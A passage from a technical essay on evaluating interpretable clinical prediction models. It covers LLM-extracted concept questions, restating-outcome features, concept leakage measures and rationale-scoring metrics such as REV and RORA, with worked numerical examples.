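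The more serious problem is that the test can wrongly flag a useful question as a restatement of the outcome. In a different hypothetical ward of 1,000 patients, 200 are in shock and 80 of them die, while only 8 of the other 800 die. Nothing else in the records affects survival. The question about shock alone has an AUROC of 0.889, no other question can improve on it, and the fitted model gives it all the weight. By every measure in this part of the testing, it looks just like a question about the risk of death, even though shock is a condition that a nurse can check for and a doctor can treat.

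### How concentrated the coefficients are

If one question does most of the predicting, it should also have most of the weight. To check this, McInerney and colleagues used entropy, the measure of evenness from their comparison with the word-count model. They took the absolute value of each coefficient, turned the values into shares that add up to 1, and calculated the entropy of the shares:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{|c_i|}}{\sum_j e^{|c_j|}}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

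*e* to the power *H* is easier to interpret than *H* because it is the effective number of features, meaning the number of equal coefficients that would give the same entropy.

CHiLL's experiments accidentally test a question that nearly restates the outcome. The researchers fitted each model with and without their two added questions, one about chronic illness and one about whether the condition was life-threatening. The second nearly restates the outcome when the model predicts death, but not when it predicts readmission. The table shows the entropy before and after adding the two questions, with the effective number of features in brackets.

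| Outcome and type of answer | Ten diagnosis questions | With the two added questions |
|---|---|---|
| Death, graded | 1.97 (7.2) | 1.13 (3.1) |
| Death, yes/no | 1.85 (6.4) | 1.50 (4.5) |
| Readmission, graded | 2.31 (10.1) | 2.51 (12.3) |
| Readmission, yes/no | 2.39 (10.9) | 2.56 (12.9) |

Adding questions normally increases the effective number, as it did for readmission. For death, the number fell by more than half with graded answers and also fell with yes/no answers. One would expect this pattern if the question about a threat to life dominated the mortality model.

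The pattern doesn't prove that this happened, because the two questions were added at the same time and the entropy doesn't show which coefficient grew. Chronic illness could have produced the same drop if it were a powerful and distinct cause of death in these patients. The question about shock in the imaginary ward above could also produce such a drop. Separating these explanations would require adding the two questions one at a time, looking at the individual coefficients, and then deciding whether the dominant question is about something other than dying.

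The measure also seems to count the intercept as a coefficient. The readmission model scored 2.31, but the entropy of ten coefficients can't exceed ln 10, or 2.303. If so, a large intercept can lower the score just as a dominant question would. Suppose twelve questions all have coefficients of 0.3 and the intercept is −3. The effective number is then about 6 out of a possible 13, even though the questions are weighted equally. Part of the drop for mortality could have come from a change in the intercept.

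Small coefficients cause the opposite mistake. The formula gives even a coefficient of zero some share, because *e* to the power 0 is 1. A model with one coefficient of 1 and eleven of 0, not counting the intercept, uses only one question, but its effective number is about 11. The values for readmission may therefore be high only because all of the coefficients were small.

The designer can fix both problems by putting the features on the same scale, leaving out the intercept, and dividing each coefficient's absolute value by the sum of all the absolute values. The model that uses a single question then has an effective number of exactly 1. This makes a dominant question easier to find, but it doesn't show whether that question restates the outcome or is a strong cause of it.

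### Scoring written explanations

Researchers who study written explanations have faced the same problem for years. A language model can answer a question and add a *rationale*, a sentence or two about why the answer is right. One way to score a rationale is to give it to a second model, the evaluator, and measure how much it helps that model guess the correct answer. But a rationale that simply states the answer helps the evaluator most, even though it doesn't explain why the answer is right.

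*REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) compares its own score with two others of this kind. *Rationale quality*, or RQ, is the evaluator's accuracy with the rationale minus its accuracy without it. A rationale that gives away the answer gets full credit. *Leakage-adjusted simulatability*, or LAS, is meant to limit that credit. A rationale counts as leaking if the evaluator can guess the answer from the rationale alone. LAS computes the accuracy gain separately for leaking and non-leaking rationales, then averages the two gains.

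Suppose 80 of 100 rationales leak and raise accuracy by 30 percentage points, while the other 20 raise it by 5. RQ is the overall gain, 25 points. LAS is the unweighted average of the two groups' gains, 17.5 points, so the leaking rationales get half the weight instead of four-fifths. LAS doesn't measure what a leaking rationale adds besides the answer, and it is undefined when every rationale leaks, because one of the two groups is empty.

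Chen and colleagues start from the emptiest explanation they can construct. A *vacuous rationale* combines the question and the answer in a statement and adds no reason. If the question is where to keep mushrooms fresh and the answer is the refrigerator, the vacuous rationale is that mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator. REV measures how much a real rationale adds to this:

$$\text{new information in } R = H(Y \mid B) - H(Y \mid B, R)$$

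*Y* is the answer, *R* is the rationale, and *B* is the vacuous rationale. *H* is the uncertainty about the answer that remains for the best evaluator of a given type, measured by its average log loss. The type matters because the rationale may give a weaker evaluator information that a stronger one already has.

In practice, Chen and colleagues trained two evaluators, one that sees only *B* and another that sees both *R* and *B*. The score for a single rationale is the logarithm of a ratio:

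$$\text{REV} = \ln \frac{P(\text{answer} \mid R, B)}{P(\text{answer} \mid B)}$$

If the evaluator gives the answer a probability of 0.60 with only the vacuous rationale and 0.90 with the real one added, the REV score is ln(0.90/0.60), or about 0.41. A rationale that repeats the vacuous one should score about zero, and one that supports a different answer scores below zero. A wrong answer can still get a positive score if the rationale offers new support for it, so accuracy has to be checked alongside REV.

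On a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, human-written rationales scored highest on REV, LAS and RQ. Vacuous rationales scored low on REV, as its definition requires, but quite high on LAS and RQ.

### When the baseline already contains the answer

A weakness of REV's baseline is that the vacuous rationale contains the answer. If the evaluator learns to read the answer there, a real rationale has no uncertainty left to reduce. Similarly, a perfect answer about the risk of death leaves other questions with nothing to add. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) showed how badly this baseline can fail and proposed a score that tries to ignore the leaked answer instead of comparing against it.

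RORA has three stages. First, a small, simple model tries to predict the answer from the rationale alone. The researchers then identify the words that most influence its prediction and treat them as possible leaks. They use a small model because it is likely to pick up giveaways such as "the answer is true" but unlikely to follow a chain of reasoning.

Next, a language model rewrites the suspect words as if the answer had been different, and the rest of the rationale mostly stays the same. For a true-or-false question, this gives one version that leans towards "true" and another that leans towards "false", while the correct answer on file doesn't change. The final stage trains an evaluator on all the versions, with a penalty that favors clues that work equally well in each. The leaked words now point the wrong way half of the time, so the evaluator learns to ignore them. The RORA score is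 the average gain in the log probability of the correct answer:

$$\text{RORA} = E\left[\ln P_{\text{robust}}(y \mid x, r) - \ln P_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here *x* is the question, *r* is the original rationale and *y* is the correct answer. The base evaluator sees only the question.

Jiang and colleagues tested the scores on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that each take several facts to answer. The real rationale was the list of relevant facts supplied with each question. For a question about Chuck Norris and a horse, the facts are that he is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. The leaked answer was a bare statement such as "The answer is True." A good score should be much higher for the real rationale than for the leaked answer, and adding the leaked answer to the real rationale should not change the score.

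| Score | Real rationale | Real rationale plus leaked answer | Vacuous rationale | Leaked answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RQ | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| RORA without its protection against leaks | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |

The scores have different scales, so they can only be compared within a row. On RQ, the leaked answer scores almost three times as high as the real rationale. It also scores higher on REV, where the real rationale falls below zero. Only RORA scores the real rationale higher. Without RORA's protection against leakage, the leaked answer scores 0.673, close to the 0.693 difference between a coin flip and certainty, so the evaluator was recovering the answer almost perfectly.

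RORA also agreed better with human judgments. Annotators rated rationales by four language models for how much each one added beyond the question and the answer. Across individual rationales, these ratings had a modest correlation of 0.36 with RORA scores, compared with 0.05 for REV. RQ also ranked the four models in the same order as the annotators, which suggests that RQ works tolerably well when few rationales give away the answer.

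RORA's scores depend on settings that someone has to choose. When Jiang and colleagues made the penalty very strong, the evaluator ignored useful reasons as well as leaks, and all the scores fell towards zero. RORA also doesn't check whether a rationale is true.

RORA would probably fail on a list of clinical questions whose answers had been turned into a sentence such as "The patient is in shock and does not have cancer." StrategyQA's questions cover different topics, so few factual words consistently go with the answer "true". A mortality model predicts the same outcome for every patient, so the word "shock" would repeatedly predict death. RORA's small model would be likely to mark the word as a leak, and the evaluator would learn to ignore one of the most useful findings in the record. RORA detects leaks by how well they predict, so on a fixed outcome it cannot distinguish a strong cause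 from a restatement, and neither can the AUROC.

### Naming the class as an explanation

Another way to judge an explanation is by whether it helps someone predict what a model will do. Since experiments with people are expensive, researchers have begun to use language models in their place. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) examined this practice in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* and found that restatements of the outcome can outscore other explanations there too.

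In their experiments, a text classifier does tasks such as telling from a short biography whether someone is a dentist, a physician or a surgeon. A language model, the simulator, sees up to 20 texts with the classifier's predictions and some form of explanation. It then has to predict the classifier's output for 20 new texts without explanations. Half of the texts in each experiment are ones the classifier got wrong, so a simulator that always gave the correct class would score only 0.5.

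When the simulators could see the names of the classes, explanations made little difference. For three of the four simulators, explanations based on concepts usually added one to three percentage points, and for the fourth, all types of explanation lowered the score. The simulators seemed to be classifying the texts on their own instead of predicting the classifier's output. With film reviews, they gave the correct sentiment more than 90% of the time even when they had seen no examples, but matched the classifier only about half the time. A study with clinicians could have the same problem, because a doctor asked to predict a mortality model's output might simply judge how ill the patient is.

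The usual remedy is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class_0", so that the simulator has to learn from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues tested this remedy with a deliberately uninformative explanation. Their *classes-as-concepts* baseline has one concept per class, named after the class, so it attributes the classifier's choice of "surgeon" to the concept "surgeon".

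This baseline scored within 0.002 of no explanation when the class names were visible. When the names were hidden, it beat every concept method they tested, with an average lead of 0.022 over the best of the six other methods and 0.138 over no explanation. The lead over the best method is small, but an explanation with no content shouldn't have one. It won because the simulator could learn from it that "Class_0" meant surgeon. Removing the class names from the explanations wouldn't fully solve the problem, since a synonym or a description could reveal the same information.

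The comparison with hidden names used one simulator with 9 billion parameters, and none of the simulators in the study had more than 15 billion or used step-by-step reasoning. Larger ones might behave differently. The recommendation to include a deliberately empty explanation in every such test applies to simulators of any size and to people. For a mortality model, the empty version is a single question about the risk of death. If clinicians do as well with it as with the full list, the test is measuring how easily they can find the prediction, and a good result for the full list is no evidence that its questions explain anything.

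### A short sequence of tests

For a list of clinical questions, the useful parts of these methods fit together in the following order.

1. Write down several names for the outcome, including lay terms and near-synonyms. Compare the property in each question with every name, and mark the closest matches.
2. Fit a model to each question alone. Mark any question whose AUROC comes close to that of the full list.
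3. Remove each marked question, refit the model, and record how the AUROC and the other coefficients change.
4. Show the marked questions to a clinician, together with these results. For each one, the clinician decides whether a colleague could establish the answer from the record without judging how likely the outcome is, and what a "yes" would tell the reader.
5. Before claiming that the explanations help anyone, test them against a model that contains only a restating question.

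The fourth step needs human judgement. A program can carry out the comparisons in the first three, but in the imaginary ward it would mark both "Is the patient in shock?" and "Is the patient at risk of death?", and no one could tell from the numbers which to keep and which to delete. If the list is short enough, the clinician should also read the unmarked questions, because a restatement in unfamiliar words would pass all three automatic steps if the extractor answered it badly.

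## Checking what the answers contain

A list of questions can pass all of these tests and still produce answers with *concept leakage*, which occurs when a feature's value carries more information about the target than the property it is named after does. Suppose an extractor is asked whether a patient is in shock. Among patients who aren't, it gives 0.10 for most but 0.30 for those with cancer, because their notes describe someone more seriously ill. A clinician would rightly approve the question, but the answer partly reflects whether the patient has cancer.

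Leakage makes corrections unsafe. A doctor who knows that this patient's circulation is normal would change the 0.30 to zero and unknowingly remove the part of the predicted risk that came from the cancer. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. The right treatment depends partly on whether the cancer has spread. None of the biopsy's concepts covers this, so the model may learn to encode it in the value for tumor grade. Correcting the grade would then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

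### How the target gets into an answer

A graded answer can carry more extra information than a yes or a no. Two patients without an infection might get 0.05 and 0.25, and the difference could reflect anything in their notes, even the length. CHiLL keeps the highest value from up to four chunks of text, and the highest of four values tends to exceed a single value even when all four are noise. Suppose each chunk from an uninfected patient gives 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20 with equal probability. The feature then averages 0.12 for a patient with one chunk and 0.18 for a patient with four. If sicker patients have longer notes, the infection feature will help predict death among people who have no infection. Rounding to yes or no would remove this effect, because all these values are well below 0.5.

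The overall picture of the patient in a note may also affect every answer the extractor gives. Psychologists call this the halo effect in human raters. A note full of emergency calls could raise the values for infection, kidney failure and heart failure together, regardless of what it reports about each. One simple test is to add a question that should be unrelated to survival, such as "Is the patient left-handed?" If its graded answers predict death better than chance, they contain information about something other than handedness. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier leakage tests based on the same idea, which keep only the concepts known to be irrelevant and measure how well a model can still predict from them.

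Sometimes the text states the outcome, as many of CHiLL's X-ray reports did. Kerley B lines are a known sign of pulmonary edema, so if a report mentions edema, the question about Kerley B lines is likely to be answered "yes" from the diagnosis alone, even if the report never describes any lines. Models that read the words directly benefit even more. A BERT model reached an AUROC of 0.991 on this task and the largest word-count model reached 0.952, compared with 0.889 for CHiLL's graded answers. McInerney and colleagues attribute part of that advantage to the stated labels and think it is unlikely to exist in natural tasks.

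CHiLL's extractor never trains on the target, so it isn't optimized to encode deaths in its answers. But the logistic regression will use any difference between the answers for patients who died and those for patients who survived, whatever its cause.

### Why graded answers predicted death better

With graded answers, CHiLL's mortality model reached an AUROC of 0.806. With yes/no answers it reached 0.719, the largest gap of the four tasks.

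The gap may be harmless. Rounding discards the extractor's uncertainty about whether a patient has an infection, and can put the cut-off in the wrong place. If an extractor never rates an infection above 0.40, rounding turns every answer into "no", although the graded values might still rank the patients correctly. In both cases the graded answers predict death better because they are better measurements of infection.

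The gap could also come from leakage, and another comparison gives some reason to suspect it. Ten of CHiLL's questions were about diagnoses that the hospital had recorded codes for, so McInerney and colleagues could fit the same model to the codes.

| Target | Recorded codes | Yes/no answers | Graded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.697 | 0.699 | 0.752 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.645 | 0.589 | 0.614 |
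| Groups of diagnoses | 0.798 | 0.651 | 0.705 |

The codes had a built-in advantage in the last row because the researchers derived those targets from codes. The codes also did better than either kind of answer for readmission. Death was the only target for which the graded answers beat the codes they were supposed to reproduce.

An overall impression of severity in the answers would help most with predicting death, which fits the pattern better than noise in the diagnosis codes does. The codes are known to be noisy, so a faithful extractor could beat them, but that noise should have helped it on readmission too. The evidence is circumstantial, and the 95% confidence intervals for 0.752 and 0.697 overlap slightly. The graded values might also reflect how severe each condition was, which goes beyond the question but is still about that condition.

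Separating these explanations requires an experiment that CHiLL does not include. Doctors who don't know the outcomes would read a sample of records and decide which patients had an infection. An analyst would then check whether, among the patients without an infection, the graded infection answers still predict who died. If the answers contain only uncertainty about infection, the AUROC in this group should usually be close to 0.5. A much higher value would point to leakage. The analyst would repeat this for the patients with an infection, and for each of the other questions.

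One complication is that doubt about a concept can itself be informative. *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) shows this with sets of dots on a plane. Each dot has a concept and a target, both either yes or no. In one set, the concept is unrelated to the target, so a model that uses only the concept should do no better than guessing. But the graded concept value depends on how far a dot is from the line between "yes" and "no", and dots with different targets lie at different distances, so the graded value reveals the target. In another set, all the dots with one of the two targets lie where "yes" and "no" overlap. Nobody could tell which concept value those dots have, so doubt about the concept is a legitimate clue to the target.

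The researchers tried to remove the leaked information while preserving the concept model's uncertainty. They ran the model many times with random parts switched off, rounded each result to yes or no, and averaged the rounded results. The table shows the share of targets that each version predicted correctly.

| Set of dots | One yes/no answer | Average of many yes/no answers | Graded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
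| Concept unrelated to the target | 0.495 | 0.497 | 0.856 |
| Same concept value for every dot | 0.474 | 0.487 | 0.981 |
| Doubt about the concept indicates the target | 0.519 | 0.952 | 0.997 |

Averaging worked as they intended on these sets. They also repeated an earlier test in which a model has concepts only for the digits 3 and 4 and has to tell odd digits from even ones in a set without any 3s or 4s. The model was right 67% of the time with graded answers and 50% of the time with averaged answers.

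A language model needs a different version of this method. Asking it the same question about the same text many times and counting the "yes" answers would only reproduce the graded value, because a probability of 0.60 gives about 60 "yes" answers in 100. The designer would have to vary something, such as the wording of the question. In the experiment with the doctors, a more direct solution is to have them also rate how strongly each record suggests an infection. If the extractor's values don't predict death among patients with the same rating, the extra information was legitimate doubt.

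### Measuring the extra information

Parisini and colleagues turned the idea of leakage into a number, the *concepts-task leakage score*. Write *c* for the true value of a concept, *ĉ* for the value the model uses, and *Y* for the target. *H(Y)* is the uncertainty about the target before anyone looks at an answer, and *I* is the amount by which an answer reduces it. The score is

$$\text{CTL} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c;Y)}{H(Y)} - \frac{I(c;Y)}{H(Y)}\right)$$

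It is the share of the uncertainty that the model's answer removes, minus the share that the true answer would remove. A negative difference counts as zero because it means the model learned the concept badly.

As an example, suppose the extractor answers the question about shock as follows for the 1,000 imaginary patients with shock, cancer, both or neither.

| Condition | Patients | Deaths | Graded answer about shock |
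|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 700 | 28 | 0.10 |
| Cancer only | 100 | 20 | 0.30 |
| Shock only | 150 | 30 | 0.80 |
| Both | 50 | 30 | 0.90 |

Every answer is correct when rounded at one half. Overall, 10.8% of the patients die, which gives an uncertainty of 0.3423 (using natural logarithms). The true answer to whether a patient is in shock separates 200 patients with a 30% death rate from 800 with a 6% death rate. This lowers the average uncertainty to 0.3037, a reduction of 11.3%. The graded answer identifies all four groups and lowers the uncertainty to 0.2763, a reduction of 19.3%. The leakage score is the difference between the two reductions, 0.193 − 0.113 = 0.080.

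An accuracy check would have missed this, and the same happens with trained models. Parisini and colleagues compared two models that both identified the concepts in images of simple 3D shapes with an accuracy of 1.000. When they replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model did as well as a model trained on the true concepts, and the other fell 67 percentage points short. Across eight datasets, the leakage score's correlation with this kind of shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, and was lowest for images of skin lesions, the only medical data among the eight.

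Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, propose a different measure, which is how much the model's answers reveal about the target once the true answers are known:

$$I(Y;\hat c \mid c) = H(Y \mid c) - H(Y \mid \hat c, c)$$

They estimate it by training one classifier on the true answers and another on the true answers plus the model's answers, then comparing the classifiers' average log losses. In their tests on synthetic data, the estimate generally fell as they reduced the leakage, as it should. A few estimates were negative, which is impossible for the real quantity.

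The next table shows both measures for the same 1,000 patients. The last column shows Makonnen and colleagues' measure divided by *H(Y)* to put it on the same scale.

| Question, and what the answer reflects | Removed by the model's answer | Removed by the true answer | CTL | Extra once the true answer is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock: only shock | 0.113 | 0.113 | 0 | 0 |
| Shock: shock and cancer | 0.193 | 0.113 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
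| Shock: only cancer | 0.103 | 0.113 | 0 | 0.080 |
| Risk of death: the exact risk | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, the extractor ignores shock and answers according to whether the patient has cancer. The leakage score is still zero because cancer is slightly less informative about death than shock is. Makonnen and colleagues' measure detects the problem as long as the list has no question about cancer. If it had one, the true answers would already include cancer. Parisini and colleagues have a second score for information that leaks from one concept into another.

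Neither measure detects that the question in the last row restates the outcome. The true answer to "What is the patient's risk of death?" is as informative as any answer can be, so a perfect extractor adds no information to it. If a designer used the patient's eventual death as the true answer, any extractor would get a leakage score of zero, because no extracted answer can be more informative about the outcome than the outcome itself. A low score therefore means little until a clinician has removed the questions that restate the outcome.

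### How much leakage researchers have found

Most of the measurements come from image models. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compared *hard* models, which pass yes/no concepts to the second stage, with *soft* models, which pass graded values or lists of numbers. On the concepts-task leakage score, the hard models had almost no leakage on any of three photo collections. The soft models consistently had more, but they also gained accuracy.

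| Photo collection | Concepts | Classes | Hard models | Soft models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 112 | 200 | 72–73% | 70–74% |
| Animals and objects (PartImageNet) | 40 | 158 | 9–10% | 71–75% |
| Everyday objects (Pascal-Part) | 89 | 20 | 52–70% | 80–83% |

In the second row, a model that received the true yes/no concepts for PartImageNet got only about 12% of the photos right, because 40 coarse body parts can't distinguish 158 classes. The soft models scored about 60 percentage points higher, so most of their accuracy came from something other than whether each part was present. Yet hard and soft models both identified the parts with 98% to 99% accuracy. On the birds, where the list of concepts was good enough for the task, the two kinds did about equally well.

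Training these models on the target rewarded them for putting extra information into the concepts. CHiLL's extractor was not trained on the target, so its leakage is probably smaller. But the comparison suggests that leakage can add more to predictions when the list of concepts is short, and twelve questions is a short list for predicting death.

Yes/no answers can also leak if the extractor's mistakes correlate with the target, for example if it wrongly answers "yes" about shock mainly for patients who are dying of something else. An answer that is always right can't leak, because it equals the true value. Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier work that also found leakage in yes/no concepts, though it was weaker.

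Debole and colleagues studied a case closer to CHiLL, in which AI models supply the concept labels. For one system, they asked LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, whether each concept was present in each training photo, then trained a concept model on the yes/no answers. Three other systems got their labels from other models that connect images with text. To score leakage, they started with the concepts least related to the target and added the others one by one. At each step, they compared how well the model's concept values and the true values predicted the target. The score is the average advantage of the model's values, on a scale from 0 to 1.

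| Source of the concept labels | Faces (CelebA) | Birds (CUB) | Synthetic shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing expert labels | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| LLaVA's yes/no answers | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Three other systems | 0.42–0.92 | 0.01–0.02 | 0.06–0.81 |

When the task was to predict gender from faces, the model trained on LLaVA's answers leaked almost as much as the scale allows. It predicted gender exactly as well as the model trained on expert labels, so its accuracy didn't reveal the leakage. With birds, the expert labels led to the most leakage. These results show that leakage on one task is a poor guide to leakage on another. They don't support a general rule that labels from AI models leak more, and LLaVA is also weak by current standards. A low leakage score doesn't mean that the concepts are good, either. The system that scored 0.06 on the synthetic shapes predicted the target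 little better than chance.

### Checking the answers to a clinical list

An expert should label a sample of records first, because several of the other checks need true answers for comparison. This takes time, since CHiLL's 50 reports and 105 features required 5,250 judgements. A finding that occurs in 2% of reports still has a 36% chance of being absent from a sample of 50, and McInerney and colleagues had to leave out features that were absent when they calculated AUROCs. Fifty records are also too few to detect leakage. If one patient in ten dies, the sample will contain about five deaths, so a leakage test needs several hundred records or a sample with extra deaths. The expert must not know the outcomes, or the labels may also leak information about them.

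A team can first try this step on synthetic data. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) generate fictional robots as images, text or tables, with a known rule that determines each robot's type from its body parts. The true answers are known without manual labelling, but an extractor that describes robots correctly may still misjudge patients.

The extractor can also quote the passage that supports each answer. A program can confirm that the quotation is in the record, and a person can judge in seconds whether it supports the answer. For the edema report, a quotation that only names edema would show that the "yes" for Kerley B lines came from the diagnosis. Quoting makes extraction slower and more expensive, and somebody still has to read the quotations. A language model can also produce an answer for one reason and then find a passage that fits it. The check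 works poorly for a "no", which usually has no passage to quote. This matters because omissions were the main weakness of the newer models that Cahoon and colleagues tested on patient records.

It is easy to keep the target out of the prompt. If the extractor is told "We are predicting death. Is the patient in shock?", the patient's prospects could easily affect its answer. Asking each question separately, as CHiLL did, is also safer because an answer about one condition can't influence the next. The designer can run a few hundred records with and without the target in the prompt to see whether the answers change. Even if they don't, the extractor may still be responding to the severity of the illness, which is plain from the notes. The earlier filters can't replace this check because they cover only the question's wording, not the instructions around it.

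Comparing yes/no answers with graded ones also takes little computation if the system has stored the probabilities, because only the second stage needs refitting. The designer should use the training records to choose each question's cut-off, preferably to match the expert's labels, so that a badly placed cut-off isn't mistaken for leakage. Any remaining gap in performance could come from real uncertainty or leakage, and the team needs the expert's labels to tell which. A small gap doesn't rule out leakage through wrong yes/no answers. If the team can't explain a large gap, yes/no answers are the safer choice for a model that doctors will read, but they can reduce performance substantially, as they did for CHiLL.

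Finally, the designer should remove any text that somebody wrote after learning the outcome, then extract the answers again. For a mortality model, this includes checking whether any patients died before the cut-off. Radiology reports usually end with an "impression" that states the diagnosis, so a model meant to explain that diagnosis should be given only the findings above it. Removing text this way requires reliable timestamps or section headings. It also discards real evidence along with the stated outcome, so a drop in AUROC doesn't show how much of the earlier performance came from leakage. Earlier notes where staff recorded what they expected to happen are still left in.

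## How much predictive power distinct questions cost

A list of distinct questions may predict worse than a single question that restates the outcome. Most published comparisons use direct prediction in place of the single question, which is a fair substitute because both require the same judgement. The results depend heavily on which outcome is being predicted.

### CHiLL's results from 2023

The table gives the AUROCs that McInerney and colleagues obtained using graded answers. The numbers are dated, but they compare several approaches on the same patients. Most have a margin of error of 0.02 to 0.03.

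| Model | Death in hospital | Readmission within 30 days | Chest X-ray labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten diagnosis questions | 0.752 | 0.614 | – |
| The same ten plus two broader questions | 0.806 | 0.626 | – |
| The radiologist's 105 questions | – | – | 0.889 |
| Direct prediction | 0.816 | 0.579 | 0.800 |
| Counts of 100 words | 0.787 | 0.613 | 0.881 |
| Counts of 30,000 words | 0.872 | 0.694 | 0.952 |
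| BERT | 0.874 | 0.661 | 0.991 |

For death, the full list of questions comes within 0.010 of direct prediction, but it includes whether the condition is life-threatening, which may not be distinct from death. The ten diagnosis questions are clearly distinct from death, and they trail direct prediction by 0.064. McInerney and colleagues added the two broader questions at the same time, so leaving out only the life-threatening question would probably give a gap between those two figures.

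A good list of questions might lose even less than 0.064, because these ten cover the most common diagnosis codes and were not chosen to predict death. They include long-term high blood pressure but not dangerously low blood pressure or how alert the patient is. Adding more diagnosis codes brought no appreciable improvement in early experiments, which suggests that the list needed other kinds of questions.

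The order reverses for readmission, where the ten diagnosis questions beat direct prediction by 0.035 and the full list by 0.047. The list did better because it combined several answers with weights learned from past patients. Fitting a coefficient to Flan-T5's direct answer would not have closed the gap, because it would not have improved the ranking of the patients.

The advantage of the radiologist's questions on X-rays is less clear than the large average gap suggests. Direct prediction did better on four of the 12 labels: edema, atelectasis, fracture and, very slightly, pneumonia. It did worst on "no finding", where it ranked most pairs backwards, and reversing its predictions for that label would cut the average gap across the 12 labels from 0.10 to 0.06. Some of the radiologist's questions also nearly restated several of the labels, so the lead can't be attributed only to the questions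 being distinct.

In CHiLL's fourth task, predicting 28 groups of diagnoses, the twelve questions had an average AUROC of 0.719 and direct prediction 0.711, and each did better on 14 of the groups. Which did better depended on whether the list covered the outcome, by distinct questions or otherwise. The hospital's own codes for the ten diagnoses show how much the list could have revealed about each group if the extractor had made no mistakes. Those codes averaged 0.91 in the groups where the questions did better and 0.68 where direct prediction did better. For stroke and related conditions, which the ten diagnoses hardly covered, the questions scored 0.709 and direct prediction 0.841. For heart failure, the questions scored 0.770 and direct prediction 0.704, but the codes scored 0.979, so at least one question must have come close to defining the target.

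Both approaches usually performed worse than models trained on the full text. Replacing BERT with the ten diagnosis questions lowers the score for predicting death by 0.122, about twice the loss relative to direct prediction. The gap is smaller when labelled patients are scarce. McInerney and colleagues found that their small models could match or beat the larger models with few labelled examples, but stopped improving after relatively little training data.

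### Newer models and the same two outcomes

More recent language models also predict death better than readmission. Hou, Fang and Wang (2026), in *Role-Specialized Mixture-of-Agents with Open-Weight LLMs for Clinical Prediction*, tested several models, without training them, on records from MIMIC-IV, a later version of the database that CHiLL used. A single large open model, gpt-oss-120B, predicted death with an AUROC of 0.763.

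For readmission within 15 days, none of the untrained language models was right more than 54% of the time, while always predicting "no readmission" would have been right 53.5% of the time. Models trained on labelled patients were right 62% to 74% of the time, so the records contained useful information that the untrained models failed to use. Hou and colleagues instead attribute the untrained models' poor results to a weak link between hospital records and what happens after discharge.

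Predicting death directly isn't reliably accurate either, because a question that restates the outcome depends on how well the model can answer it. In *Is Clinical Text Enough?* (2026), small language models with 4 to 7 billion parameters did poorly at predicting deaths among heart failure patients from French clinical notes.

### The three questions in "Paging Dr. GPT"

The study by Anderson and colleagues shows how reasonable steps can leave a team with restating questions. They used the records of 14,011 patients on their first admission to a cardiac intensive-care unit, all of whom left the hospital alive. They predicted death within 90 days, death within a year and readmission within 90 days.

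The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini each patient's discharge summary, which doctors write at the end of a hospital stay. After testing prompts on 100 notes, they replaced their organ-system questions with three general ones that predicted equally well. GPT-4o-mini rated the patient's risk of death, risk of readmission and overall health, each from 1 to 100.

They then fitted logistic regressions to 70% of the patients and tested them on the rest. For comparison, they used 70 features from the structured part of the record, such as lab results, demographics and other illnesses.

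| Target | AUROC, 70 record features | AUROC, GPT's three answers | AUROC, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within a year | 0.829 | 0.866 | 0.886 |
| Death within 90 days | 0.843 | 0.864 | 0.884 |
| Readmission within 90 days | 0.666 | 0.711 | 0.720 |

Adding GPT's three answers to the record features raised the AUROC by an average of 0.051. Among the 2.5% of patients ranked most likely to die within a year, 58% died within that time when the ranking used only the record features, and 78% did when it also used GPT's answers. But among the 2.5% ranked most likely to be readmitted, adding the answers lowered the share who were readmitted from 21% to 17%.

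The answer to the question about death, by itself, predicted death within a year with an AUROC of 0.82, almost as good as all 70 record features. GPT used just eight ratings for more than 99% of patients, so many patients were tied. These ties left room for the other two answers to improve the ranking, as rounding did in the earlier example of shock and cancer.

We can't conclude from these numbers that restating questions predict better than distinct ones. The 70 features came from tables and GPT's answers came from the discharge summaries, so the two sets differ in their source of information as well as in the kind of question. A fairer comparison is with the dropped organ-system questions, which GPT answered from the same notes. If the three general questions predicted equally well, then asking the specific questions did not reduce accuracy. It is unclear from the description whether the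 longer prompt already included the general questions, and if it did, this comparison is weaker evidence. The team replaced the more informative list with a shorter one whose AUROC was no worse.

The drawback became clear when Anderson and colleagues tried to find out why GPT's answers helped. They read the notes of the patients whose predicted risk had changed most. Patients whose risk had risen had notes about stopping treatment, palliative care or refusing invasive procedures. Patients whose risk had fallen had often come through a major operation well, such as the removal of a cancer that had spread. None of these details appeared in the model, which had only three ratings.

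Anderson and colleagues call their method "transparent, intuitive, and easy to implement". The procedure is transparent and easy to implement because they publish the whole prompt and the formula has three inputs from GPT. Another hospital could copy it in an afternoon. A doctor can see how the formula turns the numbers into a prediction, but can't tell whether a death rating of 70 reflects a refused operation, a failing heart or a misread sentence.

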